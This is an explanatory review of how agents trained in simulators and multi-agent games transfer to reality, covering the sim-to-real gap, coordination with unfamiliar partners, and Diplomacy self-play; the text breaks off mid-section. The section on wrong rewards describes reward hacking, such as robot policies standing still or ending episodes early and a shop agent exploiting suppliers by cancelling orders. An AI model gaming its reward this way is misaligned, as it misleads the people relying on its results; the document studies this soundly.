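# Training AI agents in simulated multi-agent environments: which learned strategies carry over to the real world and which do not

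## Simulators, other agents and the gap to the real world

Training in simulation lets an AI system practise a task in a computer model before doing it for real. Developers now use this method for tasks that involve other actors, such as game opponents, customers, suppliers, colleagues and competing firms. The system learns what works with simulated versions of these actors, then deals with the real ones. Some of the strategies it learned still work there, some fail, and some unwanted ones carry over too.

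### Why developers train in simulation

Training agents in a simulator is cheaper, faster and safer than training them in the real system. *The Two Roles of Simulators in RL* (2025), an essay on research practice, explains that collecting data in a clinical trial takes months, a new version of a recommendation service needs approvals before it reaches users, and a learning algorithm usually fails many times on a new problem before it works. In the real system, each of those failures costs money or hurts someone. Vandergrift, Elelimy and White (2026), in *RL Researchers Need to Distinguish Between Solving Simulators and Using Simulators*, define a simulator as software in which actions have no consequences outside the program. Developers can therefore run many copies at once (one recent algorithm uses up to 1,024) and return the program to an earlier situation to try something else, which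 they can't do with a real shop or hospital.

An *agent* observes a situation and chooses actions, and its owner judges it by the results. One example is a program that orders stock for a small grocery shop. Every evening it reads the stock count and recent sales, then decides how much milk and bread to order. The rule that turns these observations into orders is its *policy*, or strategy, and is usually a neural network. The shop's profit or loss the next day is the *reward*, the number that training tries to raise. In *reinforcement learning*, the agent learns by trial and error, and actions that lead to higher reward become more likely.

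Trial and error with real milk would be expensive, so the developers write a *simulator*, a program that replaces the real setting, including the other actors in it, during training or testing. It tracks stock, calculates profit, and generates customers and deliveries, either from a model of their behaviour or by replaying recorded sales. When the policy does well in the simulator, the owner connects it to the real order book. The *sim-to-real gap* is the difference between a policy's performance in the simulator and its performance in deployment.

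### Four places where simulator and reality differ

Robotics researchers have studied the gap between simulation and reality for years. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies the robotics scheme to agents built on large general-purpose models, such as language models that call software tools. It defines the gap as G(π) = ψₛ(π) − ψᵣ(π), where π is the policy and ψₛ and ψᵣ are the same measure of success taken in the simulator and in reality, and traces the gap to four sources.

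- Observations. The simulated stock count is exact, while the real one misses theft and breakage. A language-model agent meets typos and languages that its training examples lacked.
- Actions. In the simulator an order for twelve crates brings twelve crates. The real wholesaler has minimum quantities and an order deadline. A tool-using agent may find two tools with the same name.
- Transitions, meaning the way one situation leads to the next. Real customers buy at other times and in other amounts than simulated ones, and real tools time out or return half an answer.
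- Reward. The simulated profit may leave out the cost of throwing away sour milk. A tool-using agent that trained only for correct answers ignores fees and waiting times.

Liu and colleagues' worked example is an observation gap. An agent calls a tool by filling in fields, and the software behind the tool often expects the entries in English. When a user writes in Chinese, the agent may understand the request and pick the right tool, but fill in the field in Chinese, which makes the call fail. Liu and colleagues cite earlier tests of multilingual tool use in which GPT-5's error rate rose from 13.5% in English to 28.5% in Chinese, and that of Qwen3-Next-80B, an open-weight Chinese model, rose from 5.5% to 46.5%. All five models tested made fewer errors in Igbo than in Chinese, so a language's rarity in the training data does not fully explain the problem. It also seems fairly easy to fix once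 someone has noticed it. Chauhan, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *When the API Speaks the Wrong Language*, found that supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on examples of correct calls, removed much of the problem and did about as well as more complex reinforcement learning.

Some of the four sources matter more than others. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) disturbed 199 ordinary tool-use tasks in 22 ways, each matched to a bug report from real software or to a published study. Across 21 models, typos and rewordings lowered accuracy by less than 5 percentage points. Confusing duplicate tools lowered it by 10 to 20 points in most models, failed tool calls by about 30, and misleading information about a tool's cost or speed by about 40. Larger models did not reliably lose less accuracy, but all the models were small or old by the standards of late 2026. The ranking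 of the disturbances is probably more informative than the exact sizes of the drops.

Even the ranking depends on how the categories are defined. *ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) found that disturbed tool output and observations were the main bottleneck, which looks like the opposite result. But its category covers what a tool returns, whereas Zhou and colleagues' observation category covers the wording of requests and tool descriptions.

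### What other decision-makers add

The shop's customers and suppliers also make decisions, which makes the shop a *multi-agent environment*, a setting in which the result of an agent's action depends on what others do. *Multi-Robot Collaboration through Reinforcement Learning and Abstract Simulation* (Labiosa and Hanna, 2025) uses the usual notation, p(s′ | s, a₁, …, aₙ), for the probability that the next situation is s′, given the present situation s and the actions of all n agents. For any one agent, the choices of all the others are part of the transitions. A simulator can therefore have every delivery route and sell-by date right and still have the wrong transitions, because its customers choose differently from real ones.

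Simulated agents nearly always differ from the real ones they stand in for. *The Two Roles of Simulators in RL* lists human psychology among the things that are often infeasible to simulate accurately, though it mentions *user simulators* as an interesting direction. These are language models that play the human user while an assistant is trained or tested. Developers of game-playing agents often avoid modelling people and use *self-play*, which trains an agent with or against copies of itself. The copies share all of the agent's habits. *Cross-play*, which tests the agent with partners or opponents from a separate training run, gives a first indication of how much it depends on those shared habits.

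Real actors may also react to the agent. Suppose the shop's agent finds that the wholesaler discounts late Friday orders to clear the van, and moves all its orders to Friday evening. The wholesaler notices and drops the discount. In principle, a developer could write this reaction into the transitions as well, by making the wholesaler's memory and plans part of the situation. But even a large set of recordings from before the agent arrived contains no reactions to it, so the developer has to guess.

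### How small errors add up

For a policy that stays fixed, a result with the name "simulation lemma" limits the damage that a wrong simulator can do to a forecast of the policy's results. Suppose the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1 and the simulator has the rewards right. Suppose also that its probabilities for the next situation are off by at most e in total variation, which is the share of probability that one would have to move to turn the simulated distribution into the real one. Then the policy's expected total reward over H steps differs between simulator and reality by at most

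eH(H − 1)/2.

The bound adds up the largest error that each step can cause. At worst, the probability e misplaced at the first step is shifted between a future that earns 1 at each of the H − 1 remaining steps and one that earns nothing, which changes the total by e(H − 1). The same mistake at the second step can change the total by up to e(H − 2), and so on down to zero. These errors add up to eH(H − 1)/2, which is 12.25 when e = 0.01 and H = 50, out of a largest possible total of 50. Because the bound grows with roughly the square of the number of steps, an error that hardly matters over a week can make a forecast for a quarter unreliable.

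Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, showed that this sum overcounts because it treats probability that has already diverged from the simulator as if it could diverge again. Their bound is about 10.5 instead of 12.25, and it cannot be improved, because they construct a case that reaches it. In a shop, such a case would be a standing order that brings in 1 a day and lasts forever in the simulator, but that in reality has a 1% chance each day of being cancelled for good. Over fifty days, the simulated total is 50 and the real average is 39.5.

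The same arithmetic applies to simulated people. If simulated customers' choices differ from real customers' choices by 1% at each step, that alone can bring e to 0.01, even if the rest of the simulator is perfect. A simulation that close to real behavior would be remarkably accurate. However, the bound describes a worst case, and many errors are harmless or cancel out.

### Why optimization makes matters worse

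Training searches through many policies for the one that scores highest in the simulator, so it tends to find policies that score better there than they would in the real world.

Suppose 100 ordering strategies are each truly worth 10, and the simulator scores each with a normally distributed error that averages zero and has a standard deviation of 2. The highest score will be about 15, because the largest of 100 such errors is on average about 2.5 standard deviations. The owner picks that strategy, expects 15 and gets 10. With only three strategies, the highest score would average about 11.7. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. The chosen option does worse than its estimate on average, even when every estimate is unbiased.

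Adopting a change only when it tests well leads to overestimates of its effect, even if it is the only candidate. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives the example of a harmful change with a true effect of −1, measured with an error of standard deviation 1. Most such changes fail the test. For those that pass, the test overstates the effect by 1.53 on average, so they look like gains of about 0.5.

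Testing the strategy again in fresh simulated runs removes part of the problem. If its high score came from luck in the earlier runs, the score falls back to 10. But if it came from an error in the simulator, such as customers who never mind an empty shelf, fresh runs repeat the error and the score stays at 15. High accuracy doesn't give much protection either. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) points out that a search can exploit the errors of even a prediction model that fits its training data very well. Lobel and Parr can therefore guarantee less for the policy that is best in the simulator. It may fall short of the truly best policy by up to twice the bound, because the simulator may overrate the former and underrate the latter. In the fifty-step example, that is 21 out of 50. This still assumes that e holds everywhere, including in situations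 nobody has recorded.

*Simulator exploitation* occurs when a policy uses errors or quirks in the simulator that do not exist in reality. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026) explain in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* that high average accuracy does not prevent it, because a simulator can be 99% accurate on average but wrong about one crucial transition, which a policy can learn to visit repeatedly. They propose training the simulator against an opponent that looks for the policy with the largest difference between simulated and real value. On control tasks, this reduced prediction error by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2 in the regions that matter for decisions.

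### The walking robot whose data contained no falls

*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, November 2026) shows exploitation in detail. It examines the Robotic World Model, a learned simulator for the four-legged robot ANYmal D. The simulator is a neural network that predicts the robot's next state from its recent states and motor commands, then uses its own predictions as input to predict further ahead. Singh rebuilt it from the published code and trained new versions on the data its makers had released, which consist of 10,000 rows covering 200 seconds of trotting on flat ground, with no falls.

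Singh then trained one walking policy in each of three of the rebuilt simulators and a fourth in the makers' released version, and tested all four in a separate physics model. The policies scored 5.13, 3.95 and 3.79 in the rebuilt simulators and 2.07 in the released version. In the physics model, the policy from the released version, which had the lowest score, fell in 10% of its test episodes, while the other three fell in every episode.

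The lack of falls in the data explains much of this. The part of the network that predicts falls had no examples to learn from, and at most 0.2% of episodes in the rebuilt simulators ended in a fall. Training could therefore move the policies towards postures and commands for which the simulator had no data. On Singh's measure, the failed policies ended up 6.6 to 7.9 times as far from the recorded data as the makers' own walking policy, compared with 1.9 times for the policy from the released simulator.

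Singh did not test on a physical robot. The policies were tested in a physics model, which is also a simulation, so the audit shows a failure to transfer from one simulator to another, for one robot and one gait. It still shows that the usual check can mislead. Singh also trained a simulator on 6 million steps from the physics model, including noisy and random movements. This simulator predicted the physics model's next step better than the released simulator did, but policies trained in it still did not walk. Singh attributes part of that result to two design mistakes in the training, so it is weaker evidence than the pilot with the four policies.

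### Training for a range of conditions

Because no simulator is exact, developers can use *domain randomization*, which varies the simulator's settings during training so that the policy works across a range of conditions. They hope that real conditions fall within that range. For a robot, the settings include friction, mass and sensor noise. For the shop, they might be the level of demand, the van's delay and the rate at which fruit spoils. A policy that relies on the van arriving at seven does badly in runs where it comes at ten, so training discourages that reliance.

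Zhou and colleagues tried this with a small tool-using model, replacing its clean training examples with disturbed ones. They left out failed tool calls to test whether the benefit would extend to a problem the model had never met in this training. The accuracy loss from misleading cost information fell from 45 to 33 points. The loss from failed calls also fell, from 31.5 to 23.1 points, or about 27%, probably because the model became more persistent. Before the new training, it had given up without a second call in 47% of its failures after a broken call, compared with 34% afterwards. Duplicate tool names still confused the model as much as before. The method therefore helps somewhat with conditions that developers do not vary in training, but most of the accuracy loss remains.

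*Population training* applies the idea to the other actors by training the agent with many different partners or opponents instead of one. It is meant to keep the agent from depending on one partner's habits, including through *simulator collapse*, in which a policy overfits to the narrow range of behaviour that a single simulated user shows. How well it works depends on whether the population differs in the ways that matter. For example, a hundred simulated customers from one language model may differ in name and mood but all be equally patient.

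Adding detail to the simulator is another way to narrow the gap to the real world, but it does not always help. Labiosa and Hanna trained pairs of small humanoid NAO robots to play football together in a very crude simulator, in which the robots are sliding boxes, and then ran the policies on real robots. Some realism was still necessary. When the simulated robots moved faster than the real ones, the real pair scored in 37 of 60 trials, compared with 50 of 60 when the speeds matched. Random noise in how the ball bounces off a robot mattered most. Without it, the robots learned to push the ball instead of kicking it, which works only when the ball rolls predictably, and they scored in 17 of 60 trials.

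But the best version of the simulator was also deliberately inaccurate in three ways. Its robots were about four times their real size, its goal was half as wide, and kicks were instantaneous, though a real kick takes about a second. When the simulated robots were the correct size, the real pair scored in only 31 of 60 trials. Correcting the goal width and the kick time also lowered success, but Labiosa and Hanna tested those changes only in a detailed simulator, not on the robots. They attribute this to realistic details making the task so hard to learn that the agents never reached situations where teamwork helps, and so never learned to work together. The evidence comes from two cooperating robots and at most one stationary defender, so no opponent adapted to the robots' play.

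### When the reward is wrong

The discussion so far assumes that the reward measures what the developers want. Often it cannot, so they use a *proxy reward*, a measurable quantity that stands in for their goal. *Reward hacking* is earning a high proxy reward without achieving that goal. If the shop's agent earns reward for sales minus purchases up to the end of the month, it will learn to stop ordering in the last days, leaving the shelves bare on the first of the next month. Singh's audit contains two cases. One test score ranked two simulators third and fourth out of nine even though their policies made the robot stand still, because a robot that stands still never falls. In the simulator with 6 million training steps, a penalty for uncertain predictions outweighed any reward for walking, so the policy learned to end each simulated episode after a single step. More optimization can make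 reward hacking worse. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites a result that when a system generates many candidate answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, adding candidates keeps raising the proxy score, but the true reward peaks and then falls.

Dann and colleagues treat simulator exploitation and reward hacking as one problem, since in both a search finds the places where a stand-in differs from the real thing. But the two need different fixes. Simulator exploitation depends on false beliefs about what will happen, so a better simulator reduces it. Reward hacking can occur without any false beliefs, as when the shelves are in fact bare on the first of the month and the agent has in fact earned its reward.

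Moving a policy from the simulator to the world therefore carries two dangers. A useful strategy may stop working. For example, the shop's agent keeps almost no stock because the simulated van was never late, and the shop runs out when the first snowfall delays the real one. A harmful strategy may also keep working. Suppose the agent learned to place large orders and cancel most of them at the last minute, because simulated suppliers never object. Real suppliers with few other customers may tolerate this for a long time, and the profit is as high as the simulator predicted. The owner will notice the empty shop, since results drop below the forecast and G(π) is large. The cancelled orders leave G(π) close to zero, so somebody has to ask the suppliers, or check some other result that training did not reward, to find the problem.

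## Cooperative games: agents that coordinate only with their training partners

In a fully cooperative game, all players receive the same reward, so nobody gains by misleading a partner. The simulator is also exact, because the agent later plays the same game it trained on. If its score falls with a new partner, only the partner has changed. Since about 2019, researchers have used such games to study *zero-shot coordination*, which means working with an unfamiliar partner without practicing together first.

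### The lever game

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a game solvable by hand. Two players who cannot communicate each pull one of ten levers. If they pull the same lever, they receive its reward; otherwise they receive nothing. Nine levers have a reward of 1.0 and one has a reward of 0.9.

Self-play maximizes the two copies' joint result, J(π¹, π²), where π¹ and π² are their strategies. Training settles on one of the nine better levers, say the fourth, because of small random differences at the start. The agent then scores 1.0 in every game with its copy. A second training run may settle on the seventh lever. Nothing distinguishes the nine levers, so agents from separate runs match about one time in nine and score 0.11 on average. Pulling the fourth lever is an arbitrary *convention* that works only with a partner that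 has the same one.

The 0.9 lever is the safe choice with a stranger because it is the only one that differs from the rest. Agents trained by self-play never learn to choose it, because two copies of the same agent can always earn more by both choosing one of the other levers.

Hu and colleagues' method, *Other-Play*, changes the goal of training to

max over π of E[J(π¹, φ(π²))], with φ drawn at random from Φ.

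Here Φ is the set of relabellings that leave the game unchanged. In the lever game, it contains every way of shuffling the nine equal levers, but the 0.9 lever stays fixed because moving it would change the payoffs. An agent that always pulls the fourth lever is now paired with a partner that is equally likely to pull any of the nine, so it scores 1/9 on average. An agent that always pulls the 0.9 lever is paired with a partner that does the same, so it scores 0.9. If the agent pulls the 0.9 lever with probability q and one of the others the rest of the time, it scores 0.9q² + (1 − q)²/9 on average, which is highest at q = 1 and still would be if that lever paid only 0.12.

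A developer trains for this goal by giving each copy of the agent its own random relabelling of the game in every episode. This is a form of domain randomization applied to the partner's habits instead of to friction or delivery times.

### Hanabi and the cross-play test

The card game Hanabi leaves much more room for conventions. Players see their partner's cards but not their own, and use up shared tokens to give each other hints about colour or number. The team tries to play cards in the right order and can score up to 25. Self-play agents learn to use hints as a private code. In one pair that Hu and colleagues examined, the first agent hinted a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", but the second took it to mean "play your second card".

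Hu and colleagues trained twelve agents with each of four methods and had every pair play 10,000 games. The first method was the best self-play method of the time. The second added Other-Play with shuffled colours, the third added a task in which the agent predicts whether its own cards are playable, and the fourth added both.

| Training method | Score with training partner | Score in cross-play |
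|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Self-play with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The scores with training partners are almost identical, so a developer could not have told the methods apart from these scores alone. Cross-play takes little extra work and shows the difference immediately.

Cross-play is less useful for showing that an agent will work with people. Hu and colleagues asked 20 members of a board game club to play one game with their best Other-Play agent and one with a published self-play agent. The Other-Play agent averaged 15.75 and the self-play agent 9.15. Other-Play did better on 15 of the 20 decks, with two ties. Yet the same self-play agent had scored 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in their random starting point. Agents trained by the same method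 may work well together because they share an architecture and training procedure, which a human partner does not.

Other-Play also removes only the conventions that its relabellings cover. One agent trained with shuffled colours still learned to use a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". The method also has to be given the relabellings, and finding them is computationally hard, as Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) point out in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*. Their alternative needs no relabellings. It trains a sequence of agents, each of which learns to play with the one before it. Hu and colleagues had tried a version of this without success, but Cui and colleagues got competitive results by training all the agents at the same time.

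### Overcooked and imitated people

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, had already tested self-play agents with people, in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, pour it into a dish and deliver it for a shared reward of 20. There are five small kitchens:

- Cramped Room, where the cooks easily get in each other's way.
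- Asymmetric Advantages, where each cook is better placed for different jobs.
- Coordination Ring, where they collide unless they walk round in the same direction.
- Forced Coordination, where neither cook can make a soup alone.
- Counter Circuit, where passing onions over the counter is faster than carrying them round.

Self-play agents scored very well when paired with copies of themselves. When they were paired with a program that imitated human players, their scores fell so far that they struggled to match an agent that only imitated people. In the Asymmetric Advantages layout, they used only the top pot and stood waiting for its soup while their partner filled the bottom one. In the ring layout, they usually relied on one direction of travel for each part of the task, and they kept bumping into human partners until the person gave way.

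To fix this, Carroll and colleagues trained the agent with a model that imitated human players. They recorded about 16 games between people in each kitchen, then used half of the recordings to build the imitation model for training and the other half to build a second one for testing. The agent started in self-play and gradually moved to playing with the imitation model, because agents that trained with a competent model from the start often let it do the cooking.

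In three of the five kitchens in a study with 60 people, the resulting agent did better than both the self-play agent and an agent trained in a small population. In the other two kitchens, it roughly matched the better of those agents. The gain was smaller than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues suggest that people learn an agent's habits during the game and work around them, which the imitation model cannot do. They excluded 41 games, many because the participants were mostly testing or obstructing the agent. With those games included, the advantage over self-play just missed statistical significance (p = 0.06).

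### Partners who are still learning

Recording people is slow and expensive, so *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021) uses a varied population of artificial partners instead. Its method, *Fictitious Co-Play*, first trains 32 agents separately in self-play and keeps three versions of each: one untrained, one from when the agent reached half of its final score, and one fully trained. A new agent then trains with all 96 of these partners, which no longer learn, so it has to adapt to them. The partners follow different conventions because they were trained separately, and they vary in skill because some were saved before training finished.

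When Strouse and colleagues left the unfinished versions out of the training population, the agent and a partner model that imitated human play delivered 4.7 soups per game instead of 10.6, although the population still contained 32 experts with their own conventions. An agent that has trained only with experts has no practice with a partner who stands still or walks the wrong way. Enlarging the population from four training partners to 32 helped less, raising deliveries from 8.4 to 10.6, and further increases up to 128 hardly changed the result.

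Next, 114 people played 20 one-minute games each. Teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered significantly more soups than teams with a self-play agent, an agent from a jointly trained population or an agent trained with a model that imitated human play. The participants also preferred the Fictitious Co-Play agent, though only narrowly over the agent trained with the imitation model (p = 0.047). The comparison with that agent slightly favours Fictitious Co-Play, because the imitation model had about a third less human data than Carroll and colleagues' model. Still, the results were good evidence that developers could train an agent to play with people without recording any human games.

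### Many kitchens instead of many partners

Carroll and colleagues also suggested in 2019 that self-play might produce more general habits if a single agent had to work in arbitrary kitchens. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*. They wrote a generator that can produce about 10¹⁷ solvable kitchens and trained agents in them by ordinary self-play, without a population of training partners or the five original kitchens.

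In cross-play in the original kitchens, these agents beat Fictitious Co-Play agents that had trained there. In 100 other kitchens where neither group had trained, the Fictitious Co-Play agents scored zero. They had learned sequences of moves tied to one floor plan, such as walking to the third square from the left, but not that onions go into pots wherever the pots are. A rule like "always walk clockwise" is useless in most kitchens, so training across many kitchens discourages it.

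Results with 80 people were more mixed. The agents trained in varied kitchens outscored Fictitious Co-Play but scored lower than E3T, a self-play method that adds random moves to the partner's play and learns to predict the partner's moves. Participants still rated the agents from the varied kitchens as better partners, and these agents collided with people least often. Jha and colleagues suspect that they sometimes lost points by getting out of the way or going along with a person's poor plan. The number of soups is therefore an imperfect measure of how good a teammate an agent is. Further training in one kitchen raised the agents' cross-play scores in the original kitchens and lowered them elsewhere.

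Varied surroundings do not remove every convention, however. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) used a game in which two agents earn a reward only when both stand on the same one of two goals. Agents trained by self-play with the goals in many positions coped well with new positions but did worse with new partners. When both were new, they scored about half as much as agents trained by Zhang and colleagues' method, which varies partners and surroundings together. This method trains a population across many layouts, keeps partly trained versions as Fictitious Co-Play does, and then trains a new agent with that population, again across many layouts.

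Jha and colleagues had tried such a combination without much success. Zhang and colleagues added a task in which the agent predicts the next state of the game, which it can't do well without anticipating its partner's move. When they removed this task, cross-play scores clearly fell. In a test with 73 people playing Overcooked, the full method beat the five others, including Fictitious Co-Play and Jha and colleagues' method. However, only the kitchen layout varied, while the rules and reward stayed the same, so these results provide little evidence of how well the agent would do a new task in a new kitchen.

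### Is partner diversity enough?

The lever game shows that training with varied partners is not always enough. Suppose an agent trains with a thousand fully trained partners from separate self-play runs. Each partner pulls one of the nine 1.0 levers, so the agent earns about 0.11 on average by pulling one of them too and nothing by pulling the 0.9 lever. However many such partners it meets, it never learns that the 0.9 lever is the safe choice. Hu and colleagues also tried training with a population of partners in Hanabi and got poor cross-play scores. Variety helps more in Overcooked because the agent can see which way its partner is walking and adjust before much has gone wrong.

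Even in Overcooked, Fictitious Co-Play trains an agent with partners that differ only in skill and conventions and all pursue the same reward. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a person who dislikes onions and wants to make tomato soup. The Fictitious Co-Play agent added onions to the tomatoes anyway, which made the soup worthless. The paper proposes including training partners with unusual preferences, even when those preferences lower the score in the game.

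Partners can also differ in the jobs they take on. *PopGen* (2026) tested Overcooked agents with partners that do only part of the work. When the partner plated and served soup but never fetched an onion, an ordinary self-play agent put no onions in the pot either, so no soup was made. Fictitious Co-Play agents also got stuck on plating. An agent trained with partners that differ in what they do, as well as in skill, put about five onions in the pot per game. Developers who train assistants with a population of simulated users face the same question of whether those users differ enough in what they do.

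One experiment found no clear benefit from varied partners. LeRoy and Kolb (2025), in *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team*, trained drones and observers to catch moving targets together. Some agents trained with teammates that used three different learning algorithms, and others received ordinary training. With an unfamiliar teammate, the agents trained with varied partners averaged 174.5 and the others 129.4, but the standard deviations were 180 and 154, and the difference was not statistically significant. LeRoy and Kolb conclude that ordinary training may generalize well enough. However, the scores vary so much that the experiment could have missed a real gain, and it tested only one game with one new type of teammate.

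### Language models as partners

Language models can start a new game from a written description, without self-play, but they still bring conventions from their earlier training. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a close relative of the lever game. One player sees a cat or a dog and can switch on a light without losing any reward. The other sees only the light and guesses the animal. Together they gain 10 if the guess is right and lose 10 if it is wrong. The first player can also give up 5 to remove the wall between them, which guarantees a net reward of 5. If a stranger is equally likely to read the light either way, signalling earns zero on average, so removing the wall is the better choice.

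Many leading models used the light anyway. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro noted that there was no reason to prefer either meaning, then chose "on" for cat. Its partner, GPT-5.2, decided that "on" naturally meant dog. Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, usually removed the wall. GPT-5.2 did worse when told that its partner was an identical copy. It removed the wall in about 5% of cases instead of 75%, but had no consistent code for using the light. Newer models show no steady improvement. More reasoning led Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to remove the wall more often, but GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than GPT-5.2.

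The wording of a game can also suggest a different choice than the payoffs do. In a version of the lever game, one lever pays 1.01, slightly more than the rest, and another is marked with a big red arrow. Either lever would work if both players chose it, but when the models had to write a program to play the game, Claude Opus 4.5 chose the arrow in all six runs, while Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the higher payoff.

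Hayler and colleagues propose that developers agree on a short text of coordination principles and give it to all their agents. In the first version, they told models to avoid any signal that could be swapped for an equivalent one, much as Other-Play trains agents to do. With this text, the models consistently removed the wall, and failures fell in six of nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2. But the text also made agents too cautious in games where partners need to build a convention as they play, and it helped little when models had to write their whole strategy as a program in advance.

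### The Collaboration Gap

Partners that can talk could in principle agree on a convention before acting. In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models do this. They gave two models copies of the same six-by-six maze, each with a different half of the squares hidden. The models had up to 50 messages to find a route and had to agree on every move, but could describe the maze however they liked. A third model extracted the agreed route from the conversation. The score is the share of the distance to the goal that the pair covered. A score of 1 means they reached the goal, and a negative score means they ended up further away than they started.

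Davidson and colleagues tested 32 models, running each 100 times alone and 100 times with a copy of itself. For a fair comparison, one of the solo tests gave a single model both half-hidden maps of the maze. About a third of the models did worse with these than with one complete map, but nearly all did worse with a copy than alone with both half-hidden maps. Performance fell most for small distilled models, which are trained to reproduce a larger model's output. In one failed conversation, one copy of Grok 3 gave positions as row and column, and the other read them as column and row. The maze's start and goal had the same coordinates either way, so neither copy noticed the mismatch at first.

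OpenAI's o3 scored 0.88 when paired with a copy of itself, and the smaller GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.39 with its own copy. When the two models were paired with each other, they scored 0.77 if o3 sent the first message and 0.62 if GPT-4.1 mini did. o3 usually opened by listing every square it could see and defining its coordinates. When GPT-4.1 mini opened with a vague suggestion to move right, o3 tended to copy that style and plan one step at a time.

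This suggested a remedy, *relay inference*, in which a strong model starts the conversation and a weaker one takes over. In these mazes, one opening message from o3 substantially raised the scores of pairs of GPT-4.1 mini and of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, even though o3 had seen only half the map and could not have given them the route. The longer the weak models had talked before o3 joined, the less it helped. The method doesn't change the weaker models' ability to collaborate, and it needs a stronger model at the start. Davidson and colleagues tested it with one strong model and two weak ones, all from 2025. Newer models may well do better in the mazes, but Hayler and colleagues' results are a reason not to assume it.

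### How far small games reach

Failures in these games are probably better evidence about other settings than successes are. A model that confuses rows and columns in a small maze will probably make similar mistakes in a large software project, where two agents may see different files. Hayler and colleagues also cite a 2024 video of two Waymo cars failing to coordinate on the road, although both came from the same company.

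The successes depend on conditions more favourable than those in the real world. The Overcooked studies measured minutes of play in a small grid, mostly with participants from online platforms, and every player shared one known reward. Even under these conditions, *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) reports that, in a study with 40 people, teams of a person and an agent generally scored lower than teams of two agents, partly because people's experience with the game varied. Strouse and colleagues warn that a more complex game might need an unrealistically large population of training partners to cover the strategies people use. A customer or supplier also often has different goals from the agent, and so may have reason not to follow its conventions even when they understand them perfectly.

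## Diplomacy and Go: self-play strategies against humans and adversaries

Self-play has worked much better in competitive games than in Hanabi or Overcooked. Programs trained this way have beaten the best human players at chess, Go and poker, some without training on any human games. A theorem about two-player games partly explains this success, but it does not extend to games with alliances, such as Diplomacy. Even in Go, it describes an ideal strategy that training only approximates.

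### The guarantee in two-player games

A two-player game is *zero-sum* if one player's gain always equals the other's loss. In 1928, John von Neumann proved that every finite game of this kind has a value v, which satisfies

max over x of min over y of u(x, y) = min over y of max over x of u(x, y) = v.

Here x and y are the players' strategies, which may include random choices, and u is the first player's average payoff. The first player has a strategy that earns at least v on average whatever the opponent does, and the second player has one that limits the first player to at most v on average. These strategies form a *Nash equilibrium*, in which neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. In a balanced game, such as one where the players take turns going first, v is zero, so a player with an equilibrium strategy cannot lose on average against any opponent.

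In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium strategy is to choose each option at random a third of the time. On average, it breaks even against a champion, a beginner or a program built to beat it. If a two-player zero-sum game has several equilibria, a strategy from any of them guarantees the same minimum average result, so it doesn't matter that separate training runs may find different ones. In cooperative games it can matter, because agents that have learned different arbitrary conventions can fail to work together.

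Some self-play algorithms average the agent's strategy over the whole of training, and this average provably approaches an equilibrium. Without averaging, an agent that only learned to beat the latest copy of itself at rock-paper-scissors would switch from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, never settling on an equilibrium.

### Why alliances remove the guarantee

The guarantee holds only if the game has two players as well as a fixed total. Suppose three players divide a prize of 1, and each names one of the others. If two name each other, they get half each and the third gets nothing. Otherwise, each player gets a third. No strategy guarantees a player more than zero, because the other two can always name each other. The game also has an equilibrium for each possible pair, so a player who has learned to expect one pair may get nothing in a group used to another.

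Diplomacy has the same structure on a much larger scale. Seven players, each controlling a European power before the First World War, compete for 34 supply centres. They write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. Attacks often need support from another player's units, and a support order works only if it matches the attack exactly. A player who controls 18 centres wins outright. In a draw, each player's score is usually the square of their number of centres, divided by the sum of everyone's squares. Seven equally good players therefore average 1/7, or about 14.3%. Players negotiate in private before each turn, except in the *no-press* version, where they can signal only through their moves.

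Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) explain in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that self-play would not be sufficient in such games, even with unlimited computing power. For example, agents that learned to communicate only with copies of themselves would almost certainly not end up speaking English. The researchers note that self-play has worked in six-player poker, but poker is highly adversarial and offers players few chances to cooperate.

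### DORA in the two-player and seven-player games

*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021), an earlier paper from Meta, tested both situations with one method. It trained an agent called DORA by self-play, without human games, once for a two-player version (France against Austria) and once for the seven-player no-press game. A player may have more than 10²⁰ possible combinations of orders on a turn, so DORA cannot compare them all. One neural network proposes promising combinations, and another estimates the value of the positions they lead to. DORA then computes an approximate equilibrium among the proposals, tries small changes to them to look for better ones, and uses the results to train both networks.

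In the two-player version, top human players could practise against DORA without limit before the games that counted. DORA still won all 13 games as Austria and averaged 73% as France, the harder side. Its overall score was 87%, or 78% after a statistical correction for luck.

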